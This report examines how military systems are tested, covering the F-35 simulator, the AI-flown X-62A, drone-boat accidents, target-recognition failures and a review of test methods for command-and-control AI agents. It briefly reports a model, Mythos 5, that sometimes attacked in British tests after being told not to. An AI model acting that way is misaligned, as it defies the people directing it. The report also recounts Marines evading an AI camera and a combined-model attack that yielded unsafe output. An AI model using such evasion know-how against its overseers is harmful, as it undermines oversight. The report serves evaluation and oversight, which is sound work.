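American weapon programmes rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell which faults were found in simulation and which in live trials. The best-documented exception is the F-35, a conventional fighter whose testers could not finish their work without a simulator. Government auditors tracked that simulator's problems for years. The public cases that involve AI are smaller: a fighter flown by AI agents, two accidents with drone boats, and target-recognition software that failed in conditions it had not been trained for.

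### The F-35's simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at a naval air station in Maryland, puts pilots in F-35 cockpits inside a simulated battle. The cockpits run the real jet's flight software, which Lockheed Martin adapts and supplies as "F-35-in-a-Box". Government software connects them to models of American weapons and of enemy aircraft and missiles, which draw on classified intelligence. Other pilots fly the enemy aircraft from separate cockpits.

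The Pentagon needed the simulator because its test ranges had too few threats, and the threats were too simple, to stress the F-35 fully, explains Derek Greer, who heads the simulation department at the site, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*. Smith (2018) had warned in a Navy briefing, *Joint Simulation Environment*, that testers could not carry out a significant percentage of the operational test points on open-air ranges. Pilots also avoid using some of the jet's functions on these ranges because an adversary might learn from them.

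Simulation provided a large share of the F-35's initial operational testing. Schmidt (2024), then the Pentagon's test director, told Congress that crews had flown 89 missions in the open air and 64 in the simulator, and had carried out 75 live weapon events. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in its fiscal 2023 report, the simulated missions were 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences, 22 defences against cruise missiles and 11 defences against aircraft.

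The simulator was about six years late. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the Pentagon had first planned the trials for 2017. According to GAO, the programme office concluded in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and that testers could not use it until engineers fixed it. Crews completed the last live trial, a missile shot, in June 2021, but the simulated missions delayed the end of testing by another 27 months. Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin kept building jets and had produced 628 for the American services by September 2023. GAO (2022) warned that the more aircraft the Pentagon bought before testing ended, the more it might have to spend on retrofits.

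The 64 missions took three weeks at most. Officials accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and crews flew the last mission on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre. Building a simulator that testers could trust had caused the years of delay.

Accrediting the JSE required data from real flights. Much of this comes from Open-Air Battle Shaping, a system that records what aircraft and ground threats do on a range, calculates whether a simulated shot would have hit, and removes the "killed" player from the fight. Schmidt called its data essential for validating the simulator. Even so, officials accredited the JSE only "with limitations", and DOT&E counted 65 remaining deficiencies, some in the F-35 model and others in the simulated battlefield and the models of other forces. DOT&E reviewed the plans for working around them and judged that the testing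 would be adequate. Simulating more missions would not have corrected the simulator's errors. Software could have listed many of the mismatches between simulated and recorded flights, but people had to decide which of them would distort a cruise-missile defence mission.

The simulator's total cost does not appear to be public. *Lockheed Martin awarded contract for F-35 simulation software* (Carlson, 2017) reported a single contract change worth $50.8 million for related software called VSim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force and Navy are now spending billions of dollars to build larger versions of the simulator at other bases, mainly for training. In fiscal 2024, 820 F-35 pilots used the Maryland site.

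It is also hard to know which faults the simulated missions found. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* describes the office's full report on the tests as classified. The public evidence shows that simulation let testers investigate questions they could not investigate on a range, but it does not show the results.

The JSE replaces aircraft, fuel and enemy missile batteries, but few people, since pilots fly both sides. Greer said it can run as many as 12 missions a day, with eight F-35s against 20 opponents, which is more than any one squadron can handle. At that rate, the supply of pilots limits the number of trials. A fully automated simulation of the armoured-vehicle drone would not have this limit, but it would leave out the operator.

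Testers have to repeat much of the accreditation work when the aircraft changes. Pilots first flew the software version called 30R08 in December 2021. According to DOT&E, engineers began adding it to the simulator in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited early in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The office also considers the programme's contracts for later versions of F-35-in-a-Box inadequate. Part of the earlier delay came from a dispute with Lockheed Martin over intellectual property in the software. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced in April 2024 that it had settled the dispute. The settlement allowed the services to run the simulator at their own sites.

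A drone simulator would be much simpler and presumably quicker to accredit. But if the Army retrains the drone's model every few months, even an accreditation that took six months would always be out of date. Testers could avoid most of the problem by running the new model inside a simulator whose other parts stay the same, and checking a few live flights after each retraining.

### Faults that the F-35's live flights exposed

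The live trials showed that the jets were often unfit to fly. Too few F-35s were available for some missions, so crews had to redesign tests or fly them again, according to POGO, a watchdog group that obtained a version of the test report. DOT&E found that the American fleet was available 51% of the time in fiscal 2023, against a goal of 65%. Only 30% of the fleet, and 9% of the aircraft assigned to operational testing, could perform all their assigned missions.

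The JSE could not have revealed this shortage, because a simulated F-35 is always available. A program that calculates daily availability from maintenance records could have, provided that the records were complete.

An automatic log would be more reliable than human experts for recording one important fault in the F-35. The jet's mission systems sometimes become unstable and the pilot has to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The jet's logistics software cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them afterwards. DOT&E recommends that the software's replacement record every reset.

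Live testers also found software faults that earlier testing should have caught. During fiscal 2025, the F-35's operational test team wrote 17 deficiency reports on software version 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in previous versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The developers had planned three iterations and needed at least 13. The software had been in flight testing for more than 45 months, compared with 13 months for each of the two versions before it.

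This is probably the clearest public case of operational testers doing work that tools could have done. Software could have rerun the old tests on each new version and found functions that had stopped working, less expensively than a pilot flying a fighter jet. Some of the 17 faults may have depended on real sensors or hours of flight, and those tests would have missed them.

### The Pentagon test office's position

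In its report on fiscal 2025, DOT&E supports simulation as an addition to live testing. It argues that live trials cannot cover every combat scenario, and that simulation can extend the trials if teams keep comparing the models with physical tests. During the year, the office approved 115 test plans and strategies and rejected two, in both cases because the programme lacked the resources to validate and accredit its simulations.

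Models of enemy weapons are a particular weakness of simulated testing. DOT&E warns that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. The intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent Navy programmes in shipboard electronic warfare. Automated tools can run many tests with those two models, but they cannot supply additional validated ones.

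The office wants the Pentagon to invest in a "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, where real hardware and software would run under simulated combat conditions. It also wants more experts in software integration and data analysis to help test teams measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. A shortage of specialists already limits some testing. The F-35's operational testers planned nine cybersecurity tests for fiscal 2025 but conducted three, mainly because the cyber team had lost staff.

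DOT&E relies on people most heavily for evidence about the users themselves. It considers measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration more important than ever as the Pentagon adopts more AI, and it notes that surveys are "often the only means" of doing so. Software can send out surveys, tabulate the answers and record proxies for workload, such as how long an operator takes to respond to the drone's marks. But a slow response could mean that the operator is overloaded, careful or bored, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Soldiers may misremember or give the answer they think their commander wants, so DOT&E calls for scientific survey design.

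A test of the military's electronic health records system shows what testers can learn by watching users. DOT&E does not describe the system as using AI, but it has many users, and testers watched them work with its new billing functions. Front-desk staff could register patients but often left out information that the billing department needed, so other staff had to correct the claims by hand. A simple program could have flagged every empty field, but the testers also found that the software had given front-desk staff new duties without adequate training. With only a list of empty fields, a programme office might have redesigned the form instead of improving the training.

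### The AI-flown X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI agents can fly and that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In its tests, the aircraft, air and acceleration are real, but the enemy may be simulated. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in it in May 2024, the AI agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat, according to FlightGlobal.

The best-known trials pitted an AI-flown aircraft against a real F-16 with a human pilot in 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The AI-flown aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Safety pilots on board (two, according to FlightGlobal) could disconnect the AI at any moment but did not have to during the dogfights.

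That record is encouraging but short. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, an AI that needed a pilot's intervention on 13% of flights would have had a 5% chance of getting through them without one, by the same reasoning as for the drone's sorties. The evidence is weaker still because the changes averaged nearly 4,800 lines per flight. The team was testing a somewhat different system each time, so a success in the third flight may be weak evidence of how the version in the twentieth would perform.

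Kohler gives the total number of changes without separating repairs from planned upgrades, and does not list faults, so readers cannot tell how many problems the flights revealed or whether a simulator could have revealed them first. The total does show that engineers can revise an AI-enabled aircraft quickly between live tests, so live testing need not be slow, at least for a team with one specially built aircraft. In other X-62A tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers swapped one autonomy program for another in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed flights with both within hours.

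Safety pilots may not always have time to intervene. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, and a pilot would have had almost no time to recognize a mistake and reach for the switch. The Air Force has since been automating part of the protection that safety pilots provide. The Air Force Test Center describes 2026 tests of enhanced safety rules, which stop the AI from exceeding limits that people set.

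The trials have also begun to use real sensors. In April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to make 27 interceptions over eight flights (DefenseScoop, 2026). A real sensor may pick up glare or a warm cloud that a simulator's designers never included. The X-62A is also a candidate for testing AI that evades missiles. The Air Force still flies it with test pilots who can take over (The Aviationist, 2026), after more than three years of such flights.

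### The drone-boat accidents

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to demonstrate the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the side of the stalled boat, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the accident, identified the boats' builders as Saronic and BlackSea. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

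A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error. The causes included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought the technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

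Noticing either failure took no special expertise. A tool could probably have found the collision risk beforehand. Another boat stopping in the vessel's path is among the first scenarios a designer of collision-avoidance tests would write, and a simulator could repeat it at many speeds and distances while dropping messages between the programs. The builders and software suppliers would have had to connect their real code in one testbed, because every part might have passed if each company had tested its own against simplified stand-ins for the others.

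The towing accident would have been harder to anticipate. A simulation of naval missions might well leave out towing, because it is a chore that happens between tests. Once somebody had thought of the simple rule that a boat under tow must not apply power, software could have checked it in every run. The public account does not describe the human errors, but a simulator with no crew cannot reproduce a misunderstanding between the people in a support boat and the people at a control screen.

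The accidents also show the danger of finding such faults in live trials, since the captain could have drowned. If a simulation can reproduce a fault, a team that skips the simulation and tests on the water exposes its own staff to avoidable risk.

### Target recognition and the Marines

Target-recognition software can lose much of its accuracy when the viewing angle or weather changes. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force program that spotted a missile well in images taken at a slant. It was right perhaps 25% of the time on images taken from almost directly overhead, though it reported 90% confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven software, whose accuracy fell to around 30% in snow.

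Automated tools could have exposed both weaknesses, but only if people had first collected and labelled images taken from overhead and in snow. Image-altering software is less useful for testing a change of viewpoint, because it can't reliably generate a top view of a missile from a photograph of its side. A monitor that tracked the model's confidence would have missed the Air Force program's failure.

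When people try to defeat the software, the range of possible changes is much wider. The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives an example in a 2023 book, from an interview with Phil Root of DARPA. According to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023), a squad of Marines spent six days helping to train a robot to detect people. On the seventh day, the engineers put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being noticed.

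All eight Marines who tried to get past an AI security camera succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind the branches of a fir tree, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Scharre, quoted by Business Insider, explains that the developers had trained the AI to detect "humans walking". A human guard would have noticed the Marines at once.

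An automated search would have varied only the factors its designers had listed, such as distance, light, clothing and walking speed, so simulating thousands more walkers would not have revealed the problem with boxes. A current language model could suggest dozens of disguises in seconds, and might well include the box because the story is now famous. Someone would still have to build the disguises and test them on the real camera, or judge whether a simulated somersault was realistic enough.

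The trial also needed very few attempts. Showing that a system is highly reliable takes hundreds of successes, but a few failures are enough to show that it is useless against a particular trick. The eight attempts don't measure how often the robot would detect someone walking normally, because the participants were looking for weaknesses, were free to choose their method and wanted to win.

The Marines were not experts in machine learning, but they knew how to approach a guarded position and had learned how the robot behaved over six days with it. The engineers had the technical knowledge but presumably had not thought of the box. For this kind of red teaming, "expert tester" may mean a resourceful 20-year-old infantryman as much as a specialist with a doctorate. The evidence is a single anecdote about an early system, told years later by an official who was there. A modern detector with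 broader training might have caught some of the eight, though the Marines would presumably then have tried something else.

### Which failures become public

These cases are not a random sample of the faults in military systems, because officials tend to publish successes and reporters look for dramatic failures. The boat collision became public because people familiar with the programme spoke to Reuters, which also obtained videos. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. That April, the Navy unit that buys drone boats had advertised on LinkedIn a successful demonstration of the software for BlackSea's vessels. The Air Force itself announced the X-62A's flights.

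Faults that automated tools catch get less publicity than failures in live trials, so public reports can overstate the share of faults that live trials find. Suppose a programme has 1,000 faults, of which software finds 950 before the first live trial and the trial reveals the other 50. If one in ten of the live failures becomes public, but only one in 1,000 of the faults found by software, outsiders will hear of about five live failures and one software finding. They might conclude that live trials find more than 80% of faults, when the true share is 5%.

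Full publication would not remove the bias entirely, because developers normally use tools before they hold live trials. A fault that reaches a trial is therefore one that the tools missed or that nobody used them to look for. Faults that the tools missed are evidence that live testing has special value, but faults that nobody looked for, which apparently include many of the F-35's broken functions, are evidence of poor preparation. Outsiders could tell the two kinds apart from a log of every fault, the test that found it and the earlier tests that missed it.

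Bias in the other direction is also possible, because some faults escape both tools and trials and appear only in war. There, nobody may survive to report them, or the military may keep them secret. A comparison of testing methods that counts only known faults will make both methods look better than they are.

The annual report of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) is less affected by this problem than press coverage is, because the office evaluates major programmes whether or not they make news. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E could judge the combat effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) fully effective. The share was 53% over the previous nine years, but with only 11 systems the difference could easily be chance. In ten of its 28 evaluations, the office had too little data from early testing or early fielding to reach a full judgement. The unclassified results include a verdict for each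 programme but rarely the method used to find a fault. The Pentagon has since moved to stop publishing the office's reports.

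## A review of test methods for AI agents in command and control

Most of the systems in those trials fly, sail or recognise targets, but Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, gives advice. It is a set of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools) for command and control, the work of directing forces. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense), the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting.

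The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the network but did not describe the tests. Many other Pentagon offices are starting to use agents. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

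In an August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues addressed the Pentagon's promise by examining how much confidence current test methods can justify in AI agents for command and control. They conclude that the methods cannot support a broad claim about a whole system but might support several narrower ones.

### How Richard and colleagues worked

For the review, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents by American, British and NATO bodies. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then asked what must be true of the system under test for each method to work. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work in operational testing, defence purchasing, AI evaluation or military AI policy.

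The review is based on a close reading of documents, and nobody ran an agent through the 240 practices to see which ones failed. A reader can check whether a method depends on an assumption that agents violate, but measuring the resulting errors would take an experiment. Classified programmes, or range crews with unwritten know-how, may have already solved some of the problems. The researchers chose interviewees through personal relationships, so the interviewees may share their outlook, though this matters less than it would in a survey because the main findings come from the documents. Many of the remedies come from recent preprints on civilian agents, and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters.

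### The assurance case

An assurance case has three parts. The claims state what must be true for a system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why those observations support the claims about the system in actual use.

Richard and colleagues took this structure from *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), which compares the approval of an autonomous system to a driving licence. A licence permits certain activities under certain conditions. A reconnaissance drone might first be licensed for light winds over flat terrain, then for stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general operations.

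For the armoured-vehicle drone, the claim might be that it finds 95% of tanks in snow. The evidence might be 500 flights over a snowy range in January. The argument is that the snow, the tanks and the model in the field will resemble those on the range. If the contractor retrains the model in March, the January results are still accurate and the claim is still sensible, but nobody has shown that those results support the claim for the retrained model.

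A British case shows how badly safety assessment can fail even without AI. In 2006 a Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that the aircraft's safety case had produced a lot of paper but missed obvious risks. People assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years. But fuel could have leaked onto a hot pipe at any time in those years, and by 2006 the aircraft was older and the air force was using it more heavily. More documents would not have helped, whether people or software wrote them, because somebody had to ask whether the old record still applied.

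Richard and colleagues think the argument is also the weak part of an assurance case for agents. A team can state sensible claims, collect data honestly and follow every procedure, and still have little reason to expect the fielded agent to behave like the one it tested.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The researchers found eight assumptions behind established test methods and put them in four groups. Specifiability means testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to design tests for it. Stability means the description stays accurate. Composability means tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. Supervisability means a person can control the system.

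| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents devise new actions as they work |
| Specifiability | They know the kinds of input in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems stays the same | New tools, databases and agents join after certification |
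| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no software update |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole much as it did alone | Agents exchange free-form messages that no specification covers |
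| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Agents work fast, change over time and delegate to one another |

One of the paper's command scenarios involves two of these problems. An agent maintains a shared picture of the vessels around a naval task group, using ships' radar, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it finds a gap, it decides which source to query.

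Suppose testers jam the ships' radar in 20 of 40 trials, and the agent finds 90% of the vessels with or without jamming. If the agent consulted an allied aircraft whenever it lost the radar, the trials show only that jamming does little harm when such an aircraft is available. Richard and colleagues explain that the test condition has changed the agent's inputs as well as its results, so testers can't easily attribute the results to the condition. Testers could fix the agent's sources in advance, but then they would no longer be testing an agent that chooses its own. Software can log every query and flag the switch to the aircraft, but a naval officer is more likely to know whether the aircraft would be there in a war.

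The agent also keeps its memory when one watch hands over to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside its observations without marking which is which. Suppose it infers on Monday that a vessel is a trawler because its course is slow and looping. By Thursday the officer on watch may see "trawler" as an established fact, and the agent may have stopped asking for a closer look. The software still has the same version number, so no rule calls for a retest. If the navy wiped the memory at each handover, it would restore the tested condition but lose the continuity it bought the agent for.

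Sample-size calculations for reliability also assume independent trials, and an agent's memory can violate that assumption. If testers leave the memory in place, one wrong inference can affect dozens of runs. Clearing it before each run makes the runs independent, but then they test only how the agent behaves on its first day. Testers could instead start separate batches of runs from memories that are a day, a week and a month old, but this would take many more runs.

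### Claims that mainly need automation

Richard and colleagues turn the first three groups of assumptions into ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. They do not sort the claims by how much of the work software could do, but the methods they describe suggest that six need mainly automation and four need expert judgement before software is much use.

The case for automation is clearest in measuring variation between runs. A harness gives the agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and records each step. The results form a baseline, and a monitor compares the agent's behaviour in service with it. Suppose the naval agent produces an accurate picture in 90% of simulated runs, and the navy wants to know whether a month of accumulated memory has cut this to 80%. About 70 new runs would give a nearly 80% chance of detecting the drop, with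 a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few staffs could do that many runs by hand every month. Some monitors keep updating their baseline and may therefore miss a slow decline, so the researchers advise keeping a fixed reference as well. This could be a frozen copy of the certified agent, run on a sample of inputs from live missions.

Software is also well suited to enforcing constraints. Testers write a rule, for example that an officer must approve any order to redirect an aircraft, and a checker applies it whenever the agent tries to use a tool. The rule applies even if the model ignores instructions, as Mythos 5 did in the British tests when it sometimes attacked after researchers explicitly told it not to. But testers could not turn "support the commander's intent" into a precise check on each action.

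Another claim is that corrections reach every part of the system in time. A harness could test this by planting a false report of a submarine, withdrawing it and timing how long the agents keep using it. The delay matters because agents copy information into summaries, plans and each other's memories, and harm can build up before the correction reaches every copy. When two reports conflict, someone may still have to decide which is right.

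Three more claims concern teams of agents. Testers would have to show how far a team's behavior differs from what tests of the individual agents would suggest, observe the messages between agents, and trace a failure to its origin. Software can rerun a scenario with the agents arranged differently, garble their messages, or insert known errors and track how they spread through the team.

Tests of single agents are not enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone. An attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. They also cite a study in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Testers would need many repetitions to detect such effects, which is another reason to automate. But automated checks on messages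 catch garbled messages more easily than well-formed ones that are wrong.

### Claims that need expert judgement first

Someone has to decide what job the agent will do and under what conditions. Makers of self-driving cars list the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a vehicle, and software can then draw test scenarios from the list. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe a battlefield so completely, partly because an enemy will try to create conditions not on the list.

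Experts must also say which differences between test cases matter. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. A program that groups test cases by type would classify both as reassignments and might test only one. An officer would see at once that the second move could be disastrous.

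Defining acceptable sequences of action is harder, because an agent can reach a good answer in an unacceptable way. Suppose the naval agent correctly locates an enemy ship by asking a submarine to report, and the submarine reveals its own position when it transmits. The agent would still get a perfect score if it were judged only on the final picture. Once a submariner has written a rule against this, software can check every log for violations, but the oracle problem remains for sequences nobody has thought of.

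Language-model judges might find some of those sequences, but Richard and colleagues cite discouraging results. On the first expert-annotated benchmark for judges of agents' actions, no judge did well on every type of task. Another study found that judges' verdicts changed when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning.

Software can help tell adaptation from drift. It can log which memories and tools an agent used, replay the run, and change one memory at a time to find the cause of a new behaviour. But for now, judging whether the new behaviour is right takes a person who knows what the commander wanted, and sometimes only the commander will know. If an agent shifts supplies from one brigade to another, it may have responded to fresh intelligence or misread the commander's orders, and the shift looks the same from outside. The researchers call telling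 adaptation from drift an open challenge.

The last claim concerns emergent behaviour, which arises from a team of agents rather than from any one of them. Monitors can flag this behaviour, but some of it is welcome, since armies would use several agents partly for their flexibility in solving problems. An expert therefore has to judge whether an unexpected plan is ingenious or reckless.

A count of six claims against four understates the experts' share, because experts also write the rules that software enforces and interpret its alarms.

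Some evidence can come only from agents in service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as an ongoing decision. They want test results to expire under stated conditions and a named owner to take responsibility for any remaining uncertainty.

Army Cyber Command uses AI agents in cyber operations, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents where necessary and gradually let them do more alone. He gave no figures for errors or staff time, so it is unclear whether the agents save more work than the checking takes.

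### Human supervision

Richard and colleagues do not assess methods for testing human supervision, the subject of their fourth group. Such tests study people and use methods that the reviewed documents do not cover. Testers also cannot say that an officer trusts an agent too much until they have measured how reliable the agent is. The omission is a large one for Agent Network, because the Pentagon's main assurance is that commanders will remain in charge of every decision.

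A 98% approval rate in an automatic log could mean that the agent makes good recommendations or that officers approve them out of habit. The researchers recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also plant faulty options among the sound ones and count how many the officers catch. Software could do both, but the test would need real officers working at realistic speed, and probably surveys to find out how tired or rushed they felt. Speed could decide the result, because if a system offers a new option every 30 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check one properly, the officer can check only a quarter of them.

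## What testers and officials say about automation and expertise

The Pentagon's test director and her two predecessors want more automation in weapons testing, but none proposes eliminating human testers. The dispute in Washington is mostly about timing, because the Pentagon has already cut testing staff while some of the tools that might make up for the lost staff are still immature.

### Henninger's case for automation

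Amy Henninger became director of the Pentagon test office in March 2026. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on AI, once led the Army's modelling and simulation office, and later became the test office's first senior adviser on software and cybersecurity. She knows both the tools and the work they would change, though a career in simulation may also have made her optimistic about it. She made her fullest public statements on automation in July 2025, when she needed senators' approval for the director's job and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just cut the office's staff.

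One nominee promised at her confirmation hearing to press for automation and digital testing "everywhere I possibly can", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nominations of Mr. Michael T. Powers* (2025). She wanted to use more software to test software. Only 5–10% of the programmes her office oversees are purely hardware, she said, but the test process dates from a hardware era and can speed up only by adding people.

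Even with automated testing, the number of teams the Army needs would depend on how long people spend reviewing each update. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the Army has ten AI-enabled systems, each updated monthly, and that a team needs two weeks to retest each update. That is 240 weeks of work a year, which would take about five teams. If contractors updated the systems weekly, the Army would need about 22 teams. If software then did everything except half a day of human review per update, one team could almost keep up. If the review took two days, the Army would need more than four teams, however fast the software ran.

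Much of this saving would go to the armed services' test agencies. Senator Angus King asked Henninger how she could do the job with 30% of the previous staff. She replied that she had not been briefed on the details of the cuts. She added that the services' agencies do the cyber testing, while the Pentagon test office provides oversight and independent analysis. The cuts therefore fell on people who mainly examine test plans and judge evidence, and faster test runs would give them more evidence to judge.

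Henninger was more cautious in her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee. She wrote that the development of automated test tools for software, cybersecurity and AI had "not yet been fully resolved". She also expected AI-enabled systems to need operational testing for as long as troops use them. Cheaper tests may therefore increase the amount of testing rather than reduce the number of testers.

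ITEA, a professional association for testers, listed her office's technical director, Daria Stafford, as moderator of a March 2026 forum panel on turning testing from a "final gate" into a continuous process. According to the panel's description, digital test environments that include representative users and realistic combat are hard to build. ITEA (2026) reported that Henninger gave the forum's keynote. The agenda listed her subject as attacks on AI systems, which she was then researching at the Department of Homeland Security.

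### Schmidt and Guertin's conditions

Nickolas Guertin and Douglas Schmidt ran the test office before Henninger. Guertin then became the Navy's acquisition chief, so he has also seen testing from the buyer's side. Both men have an interest in defending an office they led, but they also promoted automation there.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025) warned in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that cutting testers before reliable tools exist could leave the military with neither the people nor the technology to evaluate AI. They accept that some defence projects use automated testing successfully and that carmakers commonly test software-heavy vehicles in simulation. But a car works with far fewer other systems than a weapon that exchanges data with ships, aircraft and command networks, and it has no enemy trying to defeat it. They write that "no black-box algorithm should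 certify a weapon without human judgment".

Schmidt and Guertin (2026) set out a fuller plan in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, written with John Robert, an engineer at the Software Engineering Institute. They expect people to design tests and analyse the results while machines run the simulations. For example, software could run large scenarios overnight across several laboratories, and people could review the flagged problems in the morning. They ask the Pentagon to fund pilot projects that automate test planning, generate enemy tactics and detect anomalies. Robert helps lead software research at his institute, which could benefit from such spending.

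The paper describes the automation needed for realistic testing as essentially a set of prototypes, but it cites a 2022 work by Guertin for this. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the judgement is probably out of date for tasks such as writing test scripts or searching logs. It may still hold for simulating combat, which requires validated data on enemy weapons that a better language model does not provide.

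### The case for fewer testers

According to Schmidt and Guertin, Pentagon leaders argue that a leaner workforce forces innovation. A staff shortage may well push an office to try new tools, but it also leaves the office less time to build them and check that they work.

In November 2025, Hegseth said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", Military Times reported. Fielding a weapon a year late can also lead to deaths. Schmidt and Guertin reply that weak testing can slow a weapon's adoption too, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. Both effects are plausible, but neither Hegseth nor his critics have given figures showing which is larger.

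Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, defended the cuts on different grounds. He said the test office had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle" and that the reorganisation returned it to its statutory purpose. That argument doesn't depend on automation, because if some of the office's reviews were unnecessary, the Pentagon could stop doing them without a tool to replace them. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called the cuts "extremely damaging".

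Companies that sell test tools have a financial reason to make stronger claims for automation. *How automated testing helps agencies meet DoD modernization requirements* (2026), a commentary published by Federal News Network, says that automated testing lets teams address problems as they arise "without the need for additional staff". ExecutiveBiz's *Tricentis Exec on AI-Driven Automated Software Testing* identifies the author as Benjamin Baldi, an executive at the test-software company Tricentis. Baldi writes mainly about business software and cloud migrations, where testers can often compare the output with a known correct result. Even so, he presents AI as supporting human decisions, not replacing them.

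In July 2026, Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the AI-flown X-62A, said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Kendall was comparing machines with human operators, so his argument for letting AI fly a fighter doesn't show that AI should test one. If anything, removing the pilot makes testing more important, because nobody on board can correct a mistake that the testers missed.

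None of these people calls for software to take over testing completely. They disagree about how many experts the Pentagon needs and for which parts of the work.

### Knowledge of combat and of users

Schmidt and Guertin write that testing needs intuition, creativity and scepticism "that only experienced testers bring". They offer no evidence that these qualities are exclusive to experienced testers, and the claim is too general to check. Particular kinds of expertise are easier to assess, starting with knowledge of how troops fight and use their equipment.

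Testers need this knowledge partly because, as Henninger noted in her written answers, a system can meet its formal requirements and still fail in combat. The requirements may not reflect what matters there. She therefore wants operational testers to ask whether a unit equipped with the system can accomplish its mission. For example, a harness that scores only detections would pass the armoured-vehicle drone for finding 95% of tanks, as its contract requires, even if it reported them so late that the tanks had moved.

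A language model trained on Army manuals could supply some of this knowledge, such as the fact that the requirement has no time limit. It would have much less information about habits that nobody writes down, such as which warnings tired soldiers ignore. The observers who watched front-desk staff use the military's health records system learned about that kind of habit, and their finding is better evidence for using human testers than anything the former directors cite.

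Military Times reported that action officers told government auditors the cuts had left them with more programmes, often outside their own background. The officers also identified gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. The auditors concluded that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but they did not confirm a case of this happening. Their evidence shows that the office lacks experts it wants, but not which faults those experts would have caught.

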